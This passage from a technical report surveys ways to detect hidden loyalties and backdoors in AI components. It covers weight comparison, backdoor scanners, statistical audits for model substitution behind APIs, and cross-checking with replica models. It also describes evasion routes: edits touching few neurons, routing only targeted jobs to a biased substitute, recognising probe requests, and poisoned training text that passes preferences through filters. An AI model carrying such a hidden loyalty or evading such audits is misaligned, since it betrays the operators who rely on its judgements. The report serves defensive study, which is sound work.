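After confirming the base model, the operator can subtract its weights from the component's to see what changed. Zeng and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas their method of planting a backdoor changes a few groups of weights by a lot. In one eight-billion-parameter model, they edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in a layer. The edited model predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of the test cases that contained the trigger, and never in the harmless cases they examined.

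An edit that small would hardly affect a lineage test, but it should stand out when the base model's weights are subtracted from the component's. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. That is the main practical reason to insist on a declared base.

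Zeng and colleagues also measured how well detection works without the original model. They trained a detector on 151 models, some edited and some clean, using five features of the weights that tend to be unusual after an edit. On 66 further models, it flagged 32 of the 35 edited ones (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%).

Those rates are better than one might expect without a reference copy, but the detector was trained and tested on the same kind of edit, in variants of the same three base models. It could do much worse on another kind of edit. The false-alarm rate is also high for a rare fault. If one in every 100 downloaded models contained such an edit, more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

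The researchers also asked two AI models to inspect the weights, again without the original. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the edited models and only 1% of the clean ones, but gave no verdict on the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean models, but also 41% of the edited ones. An operator could reasonably treat a flag from either model as a reason to investigate further, but should not rely much on a clean verdict.

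None of these figures measures how well a comparison with the original works. It should work best when the component is supposed to be an exact copy, because any difference is then suspicious. It is harder when the supplier has legitimately fine-tuned the model, since a cautious installer could try to hide an edit among the many other changes. In that case, it is better to compare the component with the supplier's final version from before release, if the supplier will share it. The two should be identical, so any difference was introduced after training. For later updates, the operator can also compare the component with the previous version.

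Comparing the weights is much less useful for detecting a loyalty that came from training data. Suppose the supplier fine-tuned the specialist on 50,000 rankings, of which 2,000 were tilted towards one company's alloys. The model learned the chemistry and the tilt through the same training process, and both are spread across its weights. The operator would see the broad changes it expected, but could not tell from the subtraction which of them favour the company. The comparison would also miss a loyalty that was already in the base model, because the subtraction cancels everything the two models share.

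### Scanning for backdoors

A backdoor scanner looks for signs of a hidden trigger in the component itself and needs no original for comparison. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe one that assumes no knowledge of the trigger. Microsoft groups the evidence it uses into three signals:

- **Unusual attention.** Attention is the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each part of its input. In a backdoored model, the parts of the trigger draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. The model's output also becomes much less random.
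- **Leaked training examples.** Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. When the researchers gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often reproduced such examples, trigger included.
- **Inexact triggers.** Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

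The scanner first collects 510 outputs from the model under different settings, because some may contain leaked examples. It finds strings that recur in those outputs and cuts them into short candidate triggers. It then places each candidate in front of ordinary questions and scores it by the attention pattern, the fall in randomness and the change in the model's answers. Finally, it tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

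Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that give a fixed response when triggered, and it detected 36. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when triggered. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a sample that small cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. When it missed a fixed-response backdoor, either it had failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or the trigger was not among the final ten candidates.

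Some hidden loyalties are similar to these backdoors. If the catalyst specialist puts the principal's alloy first whenever a job carries a certain project code, the scanner can look for a fixed string and a fairly predictable response. The scanner is less suited to detecting a specialist that gives the alloy a small bonus whenever it appears among the candidates.

The model may not leak the activation condition. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined this with a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 outputs the researchers sampled freely from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated it. They did not run the full scanner, but it can hardly reconstruct a trigger that almost never appears in the text it collects.

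The other signals would probably also be weaker. A specialist has to compare the favoured alloy with its rivals to rank it, so its attention to the alloy's name is unlikely to be separate from its attention to the rest of the job. Moving the alloy from fifth place to fourth also leaves an ordinary-looking ranking, without the sharp fall in randomness that a fixed response causes. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that both signals were weaker in the models that write insecure code, whose output depends on the task.

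The scanner's last step poses another difficulty because it needs a measure of bad behaviour. The researchers used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. To detect a loyalty, someone would have to add a measure of favour towards a particular party, which again requires some idea of who the principal might be.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a problem closer to this one, in which the investigator already knows what the backdoored model does and wants to find out when it does it. They considered only meaningful triggers, such as the year being 2028. Their methods search the model's internal activity for whatever leads to the known action, and they recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An operator that has noticed that a component favours one alloy therefore can't yet rely on these methods to find the trigger.

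Another approach is to train a simple classifier to recognise from a model's internal activity when the backdoor is active. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that earlier work did this accurately, but that such methods require prompts that already activate the backdoor; finding those prompts is most of the problem.

An operator might skip detection and fine-tune the component in the hope of removing any hidden loyalty. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training on deliberately difficult inputs made them harder to detect. Those experiments did not involve rankings, and fine-tuning a specialist on the laboratory's own measurements might well reduce bias in how it ranks the materials that the laboratory has measured. It would be less likely to correct the rankings of rival materials that were never measured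 because the specialist had ranked them too low.

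## Confirming which model answers behind an API

The operator can use many specialist models only through an API, with the supplier or a reseller running the model on its own machines. Without the model files, the operator can't compute a hash or compare weights, and it doesn't know whether the model that answers today is the one it checked last month.

The operator has to confirm which model is answering before it tests for loyalty, because a test result applies only to the model that produced the replies. Suppose 500 trial jobs reveal no bias in the catalyst specialist. If the provider later sends a tenth of the jobs to another model under the same name, the trial provides no evidence about that tenth.

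Someone who controls the routing can introduce a hidden loyalty without changing the tested model, by sending only the jobs that involve the principal's alloys to a second model that favours those alloys.

Asking the component which model it is doesn't help much, because a system prompt can easily fake the answer. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) avoided such questions for this reason in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*.

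### How common substitution is

The evidence comes from resellers of general-purpose language models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, and found the services' addresses in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three services, for a total of 24 endpoints (addresses where an API answers requests). Their main tool, LLMmap, sends chosen questions and compares the replies with those of known models.

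Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.8%) matched a different model from the one advertised. On test endpoints whose true model the researchers knew, LLMmap raised a false alarm 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised model would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so error in the tool is unlikely to explain eleven mismatches.

Seven of the eleven mismatched endpoints matched another model from the same developer, in some cases a newer or larger one, so not every swap was for something worse. The other four matched a different developer's model. At two services, for example, "GPT-5" resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The researchers chose the three services partly for their popularity, so the 45.8% mismatch rate isn't an estimate for the whole market.

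Lin and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways, which offer models from many firms through one API. They trained classifiers to identify each model from its answers to 55 questions. The GPT-5 classifier identified 97% of replies from the official API as GPT-5, and between 89% and 97% of replies from five of the gateways. At four others it identified only 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%, and the tenth had no result for GPT-5.

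A low share suggests substitution but doesn't prove it, because a hidden system prompt or unusual settings might also confuse the classifier. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) say in *KBF* that this method's robustness to such variation is untested. Their own method flagged 7 of 28 reseller endpoints across six platforms.

These studies covered different sellers, so their rates are hard to compare, but each found endpoints that did not behave like the advertised model. An operator that buys a specialist model directly from its developer avoids the resellers, but the developer can still switch to a smaller or older version. None of the three studies measured how often that happens with scientific specialist models.

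Checking a model's identity can't replace testing its behaviour, because the right model can behave very differently when it isn't accessed through the official service. All three services that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested passed the identity check for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through these services, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The researchers suspect that the services had reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

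### The problem in symbols

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe a suspect API with a short formula:

Q = (1 − e)P + eR

P is the claimed model's distribution of replies, meaning the probability of each possible reply to a prompt. R is the substitute's distribution, Q is the distribution of the replies the customer receives, and e is the share of requests that the substitute answers. There is no substitution when e is 0, *partial substitution* when e is between 0 and 1, and complete substitution when e is 1.

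Rearranging the formula gives Q − P = e(R − P). If the substitute answers a tenth of the requests, any difference between the two models' averages appears at a tenth of its size in the API's answers. Chance variation in an average falls only with the square root of the number of requests, so a check based on averages needs about 100 times as many requests to detect a 10% substitution as a complete one.

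A checker needs fewer requests if the substitute sometimes gives replies that the claimed model almost never gives. Suppose half of the substitute's replies are telltale and it answers 10% of requests. Then 5% of all replies are telltale, and about 60 requests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A 1% substitution takes about 600, so the number of requests grows as 1/e instead of 1/e², where e is the share of requests the substitute answers. But the claimed model must hardly ever produce a telltale reply. If it did so once in 1,000 requests, a checker who raised an alarm at the first one would have a false-alarm rate of about 6% over 60 requests.

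The formula also assumes that every request has the same chance of going to the substitute. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead lets that chance depend on the prompt, which better describes a disloyal router. In the running example, a provider could send a loyal substitute only the 50 jobs in which the principal has a stake. The substitute would then answer 5% of real jobs and none of the probes that look different from them. The operator should therefore use real jobs, or close copies of them, as probes.

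### Three ways to compare replies

*Maximum mean discrepancy* measures how much two groups of replies differ. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) applied it to language model APIs. The checker collects several replies to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar each pair of replies is, for example by counting the positions at which their characters differ. If both sources run the same model, pairs from different sources should be as similar, on average, as pairs from the same source. The less similar the pairs from different sources are by comparison, the larger the discrepancy. To check whether chance could explain the discrepancy, the checker shuffles the source labels hundreds of times and recalculates it each time.

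Comparing characters can produce false alarms over trivial differences. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service, the comparison flagged it in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. After they restored the space, the share of trials flagged fell to 21%.

Zhu and colleagues propose a *rank-uniformity test*, which needs only one API reply per prompt. The checker generates 100 replies to the same prompt with a local copy of the expected model, then sorts all 101 replies by how far down the local copy's list of likely next tokens their tokens tend to be. If the API runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land at any position in this order. Its positions over many prompts should therefore be spread evenly, and the Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread.

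The test's score is its statistical power averaged over every possible share of replaced requests, so a perfect test would score 1. It scored between 0.86 and 0.90 when the provider added a hidden system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data. These results are encouraging because both methods can install a loyalty, although a discreet instruction to favour one alloy would change far fewer replies than a jailbreak.

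The test was much worse at detecting quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. For two of the three models, the test scored only 0.05 when the substitute used 8-bit weights.

The third approach uses *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The checker runs the API's reply through a local copy of the claimed model and measures each token's surprisal. A reply from another model will often contain a few tokens that the claimed model would almost never generate. More random sampling settings can also raise surprisal, and API-TAIL tries to separate these two causes.

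### API-TAIL, for models with published weights

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for confirming which model answers behind an API. The checker needs the claimed model's weights, but needs only the text of the replies from the API. The researchers work at a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, and no independent test of the method appears to exist yet.

The checker first scores each reply under the claimed model. The model's probabilities at each token determine the expected surprisal and how much it should vary. The score is the reply's total surprisal minus the expected total, divided by the total's standard deviation. If the expected total is 30 with a standard deviation of 5, a reply with a total of 48 scores 3.6.

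Next, the checker fits one temperature to the whole batch. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and providers often don't disclose it. The checker tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the replies together, so this step removes most of the settings' effect. It removes less of a substitute's effect because the substitute wrote only some of the replies. In one test, a 10% substitution moved the fitted temperature only from 0.50 to 0.57.

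The checker then counts the replies that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal curve exactly, a batch of 200 from an honest provider would contain about 0.3 such replies. In practice it can contain several, because providers also penalise repeated words, add default system prompts or use less precise weights, and adjusting the temperature cannot fully correct for these differences.

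In the last step, to set the threshold, the checker runs the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 plausible honest configurations, simulates 2,000 audits for each, and finds the count that only 5% of those audits exceed. The largest of these counts becomes the threshold, which was between 5 and 8 out of 200 in the main tests. When the researchers left out the configurations that penalise repetition, they wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short replies.

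The researchers tried the method on 26 endpoints serving one of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. They had classed these endpoints as honest based on documentation and a short test. They simulated substitutions by mixing replies from other models into the batches. The table gives the results for 200 requests when the main substitute answered 10% of them.

| Claimed model and replies | Main substitute | Highest false-alarm rate | Power |
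|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | 0.035 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a sibling | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a sibling | 0.069 | 1.00 |

Close relatives are hard to catch because of the alarm threshold. With short Qwen replies, the checker raises an alarm when eight replies score above 3. If 10% of the replies are substituted, about 20 come from the substitute model, so roughly 40% of those must score above 3 to trigger the alarm. Models from other developers easily reach that share, and the method detected them at least 99% of the time.

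The audit's power was 0.00 in one setting where the substitute was again Qwen3.6-27B, but served from its developer's own platform and giving long replies. Doubling the number of requests made no difference, and power was only 0.07 even when this substitute answered a quarter of the requests. With the same model from another provider, power was 0.69, as shown in the table. The audit's power therefore depends on how the substitute is set up, which the checker can't know, so a pass does not rule out substitution.

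Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that software checks alone are "fundamentally unreliable", because text tests need many queries and miss subtle substitutions. API-TAIL weakens the objection about cost, since an audit took under $0.16 in API charges and a few minutes on one GPU. But the setting where it had no statistical power supports the rest of their argument. The main alternative to software checks is attested hardware, which can prove what program it runs.

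An operator that has the weights and suitable hardware can avoid the problem by running the model itself, as Catalyst-Agent's operator can with UMA. API-TAIL is more useful when a model is open but too large to run for every job. It can't check a supplier's private fine-tune against the public base model, because even a legitimate fine-tune would differ from that base.

### IRIS, for models without published weights

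IRIS, which Zhang, Zhang and Qin introduced in July 2026, requires an endpoint that the checker trusts to serve the claimed model, but not the model's weights. The checker prompts for random strings, such as eight random digits. Language models are poor at producing random output, and each deviates from randomness in its own way, such as by overusing certain digits or avoiding repeats.

The checker collects strings from the trusted endpoint and from likely substitutes, reduces each string to 179 measurements such as digit frequencies, and trains a classifier to tell the models apart. A string is called a "tell" if it looks very unlike the claimed model's strings. A pilot run on known models measures how often the claimed model and each substitute produce tells. From these rates the checker calculates how many requests the audit needs, and fixes that number before querying the suspect endpoint.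 Adding requests until something looked suspicious would make the false-alarm rate much higher than planned.

The same rates give an estimate of e. Suppose 5% of the claimed model's strings are tells, compared with 55% of the substitute's and 20% of the suspect's. The suspect's rate is 15 percentage points above the claimed model's, and the substitute's is 50 points above it, so the substitute answers an estimated 15/50, or 30%, of requests. If the checker can't identify the substitute, assuming that all of the substitute's strings are tells gives a lower bound of about 16%.

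The researchers simulated partial substitution with replies from 17 models, giving 272 ordered pairs of claimed model and substitute. They excluded 54 pairs that were too hard to separate, often because the two models were closely related. On the remaining 218, with a substituted share of e = 0.3 and 80 requests, mean power was 0.85 and the false-alarm rate was 0.017. Mean power fell only to 0.78 when the classifier had never seen the substitute. The number of requests needed grows with 1/e² in this version of the audit, so detecting a 10% substitution would take roughly nine times as many as detecting a 30% one.

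A provider that wants to cheat could evade the probes. Few catalyst researchers ask for eight random digits, so the provider could recognise the request and pass it to the genuine model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also cite work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint. A specialist model that accepts only lists of materials can't answer the probes.

### Whether serving differences are faults

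In a live test, Zhang, Zhang and Qin used IRIS to compare providers of the same open model. IRIS told the providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to differences in quantization and in the low-level code that runs the calculations.

Those 14 results are false alarms by the standard of Mei and colleagues, who count 8-bit weights as honest service and designed their threshold to tolerate them. A customer who pays for full precision would reasonably count all 14 as successes.

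Such a difference is weak evidence of a hidden loyalty, because if nearly all pairs of providers differ, honest providers will often differ from the reference too. The difference may still matter, since earlier test results might no longer apply. For example, less precise weights could change which of two nearly equal alloys ranks first.

The operator can settle much of this in the contract by requiring the supplier to list the precision, settings and system prompts it may use. The operator then tests the specialist under each listed configuration and treats those configurations as legitimate. A difference that none of them explains is a reason to question the supplier and repeat the loyalty tests, but it isn't enough to justify an accusation.

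Unlisted system prompts deserve the most suspicion because they can directly instruct a model to be loyal to someone. Mei and colleagues found a Qwen endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt. Their audits flagged it 79% of the time with short replies and 99% of the time with long ones. The audits showed that something had changed the replies, but not whether the prompt was harmless.

### Tracking a closed specialist

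The hosted catalyst specialist in the running example has no published weights, and its supplier runs the only endpoint. The operator has no trusted copy to compare it with, so they have to compare the specialist's current replies with its earlier ones.

Fang and colleagues' method, KBF, can check whether an API is serving the expected model, even if that model is closed. They look for factual questions at the edge of the model's knowledge, where it reliably repeats the same answer but other models often answer differently. The repeated answer is useful even if it is wrong. They store the answers, ask the questions again to measure how often the model's answers change, and later test whether a suspect endpoint's answers differ from the stored ones more often than that. Among 16 commercial endpoints, they detected all 155 substitutions that could plausibly benefit a seller and flagged none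 of the 16 unchanged models.

For the specialist, the operator can use ranking jobs instead of factual questions. Suppose that at intake, right after the loyalty tests, the operator sends 200 realistic jobs three times each and keeps the 150 for which the top four never changes. It stores those answers and sends the 150 jobs once more. Six now have a different top four, a mismatch rate of 4%.

That rate is uncertain, so Fang and colleagues would use its 99% upper confidence limit, here about 9.5%. The operator then raises an alarm if a later round has 21 or more mismatches, the lowest count that a true rate of 9.5% would reach less than 5% of the time. The results below assume that a substitute would give a different top four on 40% of the probes.

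| Share of requests replaced | Expected mismatches | Probability of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Close to 0 |
| 10% | 11 | Under 1% |
| 30% | 22 | About 64% |
| All | 60 | Close to 100% |

The cautious limit almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses a 10% substitution. Repeating the baseline more often would bring the limit closer to 4%. Fang and colleagues also have a version for partial substitution, which sends each group of questions twice and compares both results with a stored check. In simulations, it detected a 15% substitution 95% of the time.

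Keeping only stable answers makes a hidden loyalty harder to detect, because a small bonus for one alloy mostly changes close calls, and those are the jobs this filter discards. The operator should keep some of them as a second set and record how often each candidate wins. If alloy A beats alloy B in 60% of repeats at intake, about 150 repeats then and another 150 later give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. A specialist that always returns the same number for the same input is easier to track, because any change beyond rounding means that something in the service has changed.

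A provider can change models at any time, so one check at intake is not enough. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend mixing light probes into normal traffic daily or every few thousand requests. With 1,000 jobs a month, the operator could send 20 of the stable probes each week and all 150 every quarter. Flagging five or more mismatches among the 20 would catch a complete swap about 95% of the time and almost never flag an unchanged specialist. The operator should spread the probes among real jobs and replace some of them regularly, because a provider that recognises a repeated job could return a stored answer.

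The operator should log each full reply with its response time and token count. Some APIs also return a code that usually changes when the provider replaces the underlying model. In Lin and colleagues' test conversations with GPT-4o, the official API returned a single code, while one gateway returned four. These records can help the operator date a change and find the jobs it affected, but they can't identify the model.

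If the probes raise an alarm or the supplier announces an update, the operator has to repeat the intake checks and record a new baseline. Until then, it should treat new rankings as coming from an untested component. It should also keep the original baseline, because a supplier could gradually bias the rankings through updates that each look minor compared with the previous version.

These checks detect only changes in the specialist. If it already favoured the principal's alloys at intake, the stored answers contain that bias, and later answers that match them show only that the bias remains. To find a loyalty that was present from the start, the operator needs to compare the specialist with something other than its own past behaviour.

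## Repeating a specialist's work with independent components

The operator can repeat the catalyst specialist's work with independent components and compare the results, rather than only comparing the specialist with its own past behavior. Reading a component's records takes less work, but Shenoy and colleagues found that auditors often miss sabotage that way.

### Four kinds of repetition

*Running the same component again* measures how much its answers vary by chance. If the specialist picks a different top four on 6% of repeated jobs, then much of its 10% disagreement with a replica is noise. Reruns can reveal a tilt that varies between runs, but not a steady one, because the specialist then favours the same alloy each time. The specialist in the running example tilts 40% of the jobs in which the principal has a stake. If it did so at random on each call, exactly one of two runs would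 be tilted in 48% of those jobs (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), and the operator would see far more variation there than in other jobs.

Giving the same job to a second component can reveal a consistent bias in the first, provided the second doesn't share it. But if their results differ, the comparison doesn't show which component is wrong, and both could be wrong even when they agree.

*Inserting jobs with known answers* does show which component is wrong, and the operator may already have the answers. The pipeline runs calculations on 4,000 candidates a month, so the operator can assemble new 20-candidate jobs from materials that already have results. These jobs should include some candidates that the specialist once discarded, because otherwise the test would never include a rival that the specialist had wrongly demoted. The operator should also prefer unpublished results, since the specialist may have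 seen published ones in training.

*Testing the prediction physically* gives the best evidence but takes the most resources, so it works best after a replica has been used to choose which candidates to test. The pipeline's quantum-mechanical calculations can serve as a first test. The specialist and the replica disagree on about 118 jobs a month. For each of these jobs, the operator can run the calculations on one candidate that the replica put in its top four and the specialist left out. This adds about 3% to the pipeline's calculations. If each tilted ranking demotes one good rival and the replica ranks that rival correctly, the 118 candidates tested will include all 20 that were wrongly demoted that month. Sampling 200 near-misses without a replica would find about one.

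### How many jobs to repeat

The loyalty tilts 2% of all outputs, so a random sample of n jobs contains no tilted output with probability 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, 0.98ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, which requires 149 jobs. Among jobs in which the principal has a stake, 40% are tilted. If the operator samples only from those jobs, the condition becomes 0.6ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires 6 jobs.

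A sample that contains a tilted output is not yet a detection, because the operator has to tell the tilt from honest disagreement. An honest specialist disagrees with the replica on 10% of jobs, and the loyal one on 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.8% of random jobs. The standard formula for the sample size is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the honest disagreement rate and p₁ is the loyal one. The constant 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.842 sets the power at 80%. With rates of 0.10 and 0.118, the top of the fraction is about 0.765 and the bottom is 0.018. The ratio is 42.5, and its square is about 1,800 jobs, or nearly two months of work.

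On principal-related jobs, the loyal specialist disagrees 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 46% of the time. The formula is unreliable for samples this small, so it is better to add up the exact probabilities. If the operator repeats 8 such jobs and raises an alarm at three or more disagreements, the false-alarm rate is 3.8% and the power is 79.7%. An operator that requires at least 80% power needs to repeat 11 jobs and raise an alarm at four or more disagreements.

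The table adds two less favourable cases. In one, the replica is a weaker model that honestly disagrees with the specialist on 30% of jobs. In the other, the replica has the same tilt as the specialist on half of the affected jobs.

| Aim | Random jobs | Principal-related jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of including a tilted output | 149 | 6 |
| Telling loyal from honest, 10% honest disagreement | about 1,800 | about 8 |
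| The same with 30% honest disagreement | about 6,700 | about 20 |
| The same with 10% honest disagreement and a half-shared tilt | about 7,000 | about 27 |

To use the right-hand column, the operator has to guess who the principal is. The list of plausible principals may be short, but *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that testing for each one takes more work than trying out a trigger. If the operator lists ten principals and repeats 8 jobs for each, an honest specialist has a 32% chance of causing at least one false alarm. With 16 jobs for each and an alarm at six disagreements, that chance falls to about 3%, and the power for each principal is 82%. This takes 160 jobs in total, less than a tenth of the random sample. The operator still needs some random jobs in case the real principal isn't on its list.

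Honest components may also disagree more often on jobs in which the principal has a stake. If the principal's alloys are new and poorly studied, two honest components might disagree on 25% of the jobs involving those alloys. The 8-job test would then flag an honest specialist 32% of the time instead of 3.8%. The operator therefore needs a baseline from equally difficult jobs in which the principal has no stake, which matched pairs can provide.

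### Independent programs that fail together

All of this assumes the replica does not go wrong in the same way as the specialist. Software engineers made a similar assumption in the 1970s, when they proposed *N-version programming*. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and settles any differences by vote. If the versions fail independently, they will rarely fail on the same input.

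Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests with known answers, and then all of them ran on one million further tests.

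Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that about 127 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together. Some students independently made the same geometry mistakes, such as overlooking one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line.

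The 200 acceptance tests also show how known-answer jobs can miss rare faults. The least reliable version failed about 1% of the million tests, and a program with that failure rate has a 14% chance of passing 200 random tests. Most of the other faults were much rarer and would almost always have gone undetected. Known-answer jobs are far more useful if the operator chooses ones that involve a plausible principal.

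Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and reported a similar result in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to agents running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

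The studies disagree about what causes shared failures. Ron and colleagues trace many of them to places where the specification is difficult or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson, who had already corrected their specification after an earlier experiment, blamed the inherent difficulty of parts of the problem. An operator can reduce specification problems by having two people separately write the instructions for the specialist and the replica, but can't remove the inherent difficulty, since some catalysts are hard to predict by any method.

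### How often language models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of language models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models got wrong, since two good models will agree on many correct answers. On Helm, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On HuggingFace, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

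Sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6 points. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for these factors. In an extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

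*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, across 130 models, that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, including between models from different developers. These models are old by current standards, but shared mistakes persist. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

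Goel and colleagues build on a measure called error consistency, which an operator can calculate from known-answer jobs:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two components agree on a job when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose the specialist and a possible replica each get 160 of 200 known-answer jobs right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% of jobs and both wrong on 4%, for a chance agreement of 68%. If they agree on 84%, k is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. They are then both wrong on 24 jobs, compared with the 8 expected if their errors were independent.

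Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the models' probabilities where available. This suits rankings better because the specialist and the replica may both be wrong but favour different alloys.

These studies measured honest mistakes, which affect a search for hidden loyalties differently from a search for the right answer. If the specialist and the replica both misjudge the same difficult oxides, their agreement wrongly suggests that they have the chemistry right, but it also reduces the honest disagreement that hides a tilt. In the table above, a replica that honestly disagrees on 30% of jobs needs nearly four times as many random jobs as one that disagrees on 10%. The best replica for detecting a loyalty would have learned much the same science as the specialist, but nobody who could have given the specialist a loyalty would have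 had access to the replica. Shared mistakes are still a warning sign, because they may come from a shared base model or shared training data, which could also have given both components the same loyalty.

### Preferences that pass between models

A loyalty might pass from one model to another through training data that never mentions the principal. In *subliminal learning*, a model with a preference generates unrelated text, such as strings of numbers, and a second model trained on that text picks up the preference. Researchers first found the effect mainly between models that shared a base model.

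The effect appears to be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model, and not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one test, a model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals before training and in up to 50% afterwards, but in no more than 20% when its system prompt differed from the one used in training.

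*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack that is more worrying here because it works between model families. The attack produced the pro-British sentiment that survived data filtering in the case mentioned earlier. Draganov, Dur and colleagues also tried other targets. They trained several models on filtered text from one of Google's Gemma models and asked them to name their favourites. The table shows how often three of these models named the target, which models trained on clean text never did.

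| Model trained on the text | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Eleven defences that filtered or rewrote the data failed to stop the attack reliably. Even a filter model with a full description of the attack flagged less than 6% of the affected text. After that filtering, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56% of answers.

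Draganov and colleagues mostly used training sets in which all the text was affected, and the effect weakened as they mixed in more clean text. They also measured the models' stated favourites, not bias in their scientific judgements. A model that names Reagan as its favourite president may still rank alloys fairly, and nobody seems to have tested whether a small bias in rankings can pass between models in this way.

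The results undermine the assumption that suppliers with different base models and different owners are independent. If both buy training text written by the same third model, their components could acquire the same preference. This could happen without either supplier knowing, and inspecting the text would probably not reveal it. In the running example, a replica with exactly the same tilt would bring the disagreement rate back to 10%, so the loyal specialist would look honest.

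Agreement between two suppliers is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. Disagreement is still useful, and the uneven results in the table suggest that components with a shared source would often disagree. A component that acquired the preference as strongly as Qwen did for Reagan would stand out next to one that acquired it as weakly as Gemma-4 did. Known-answer jobs and physical tests avoid the problem because they don't rely on a second model.

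### Choosing a replica

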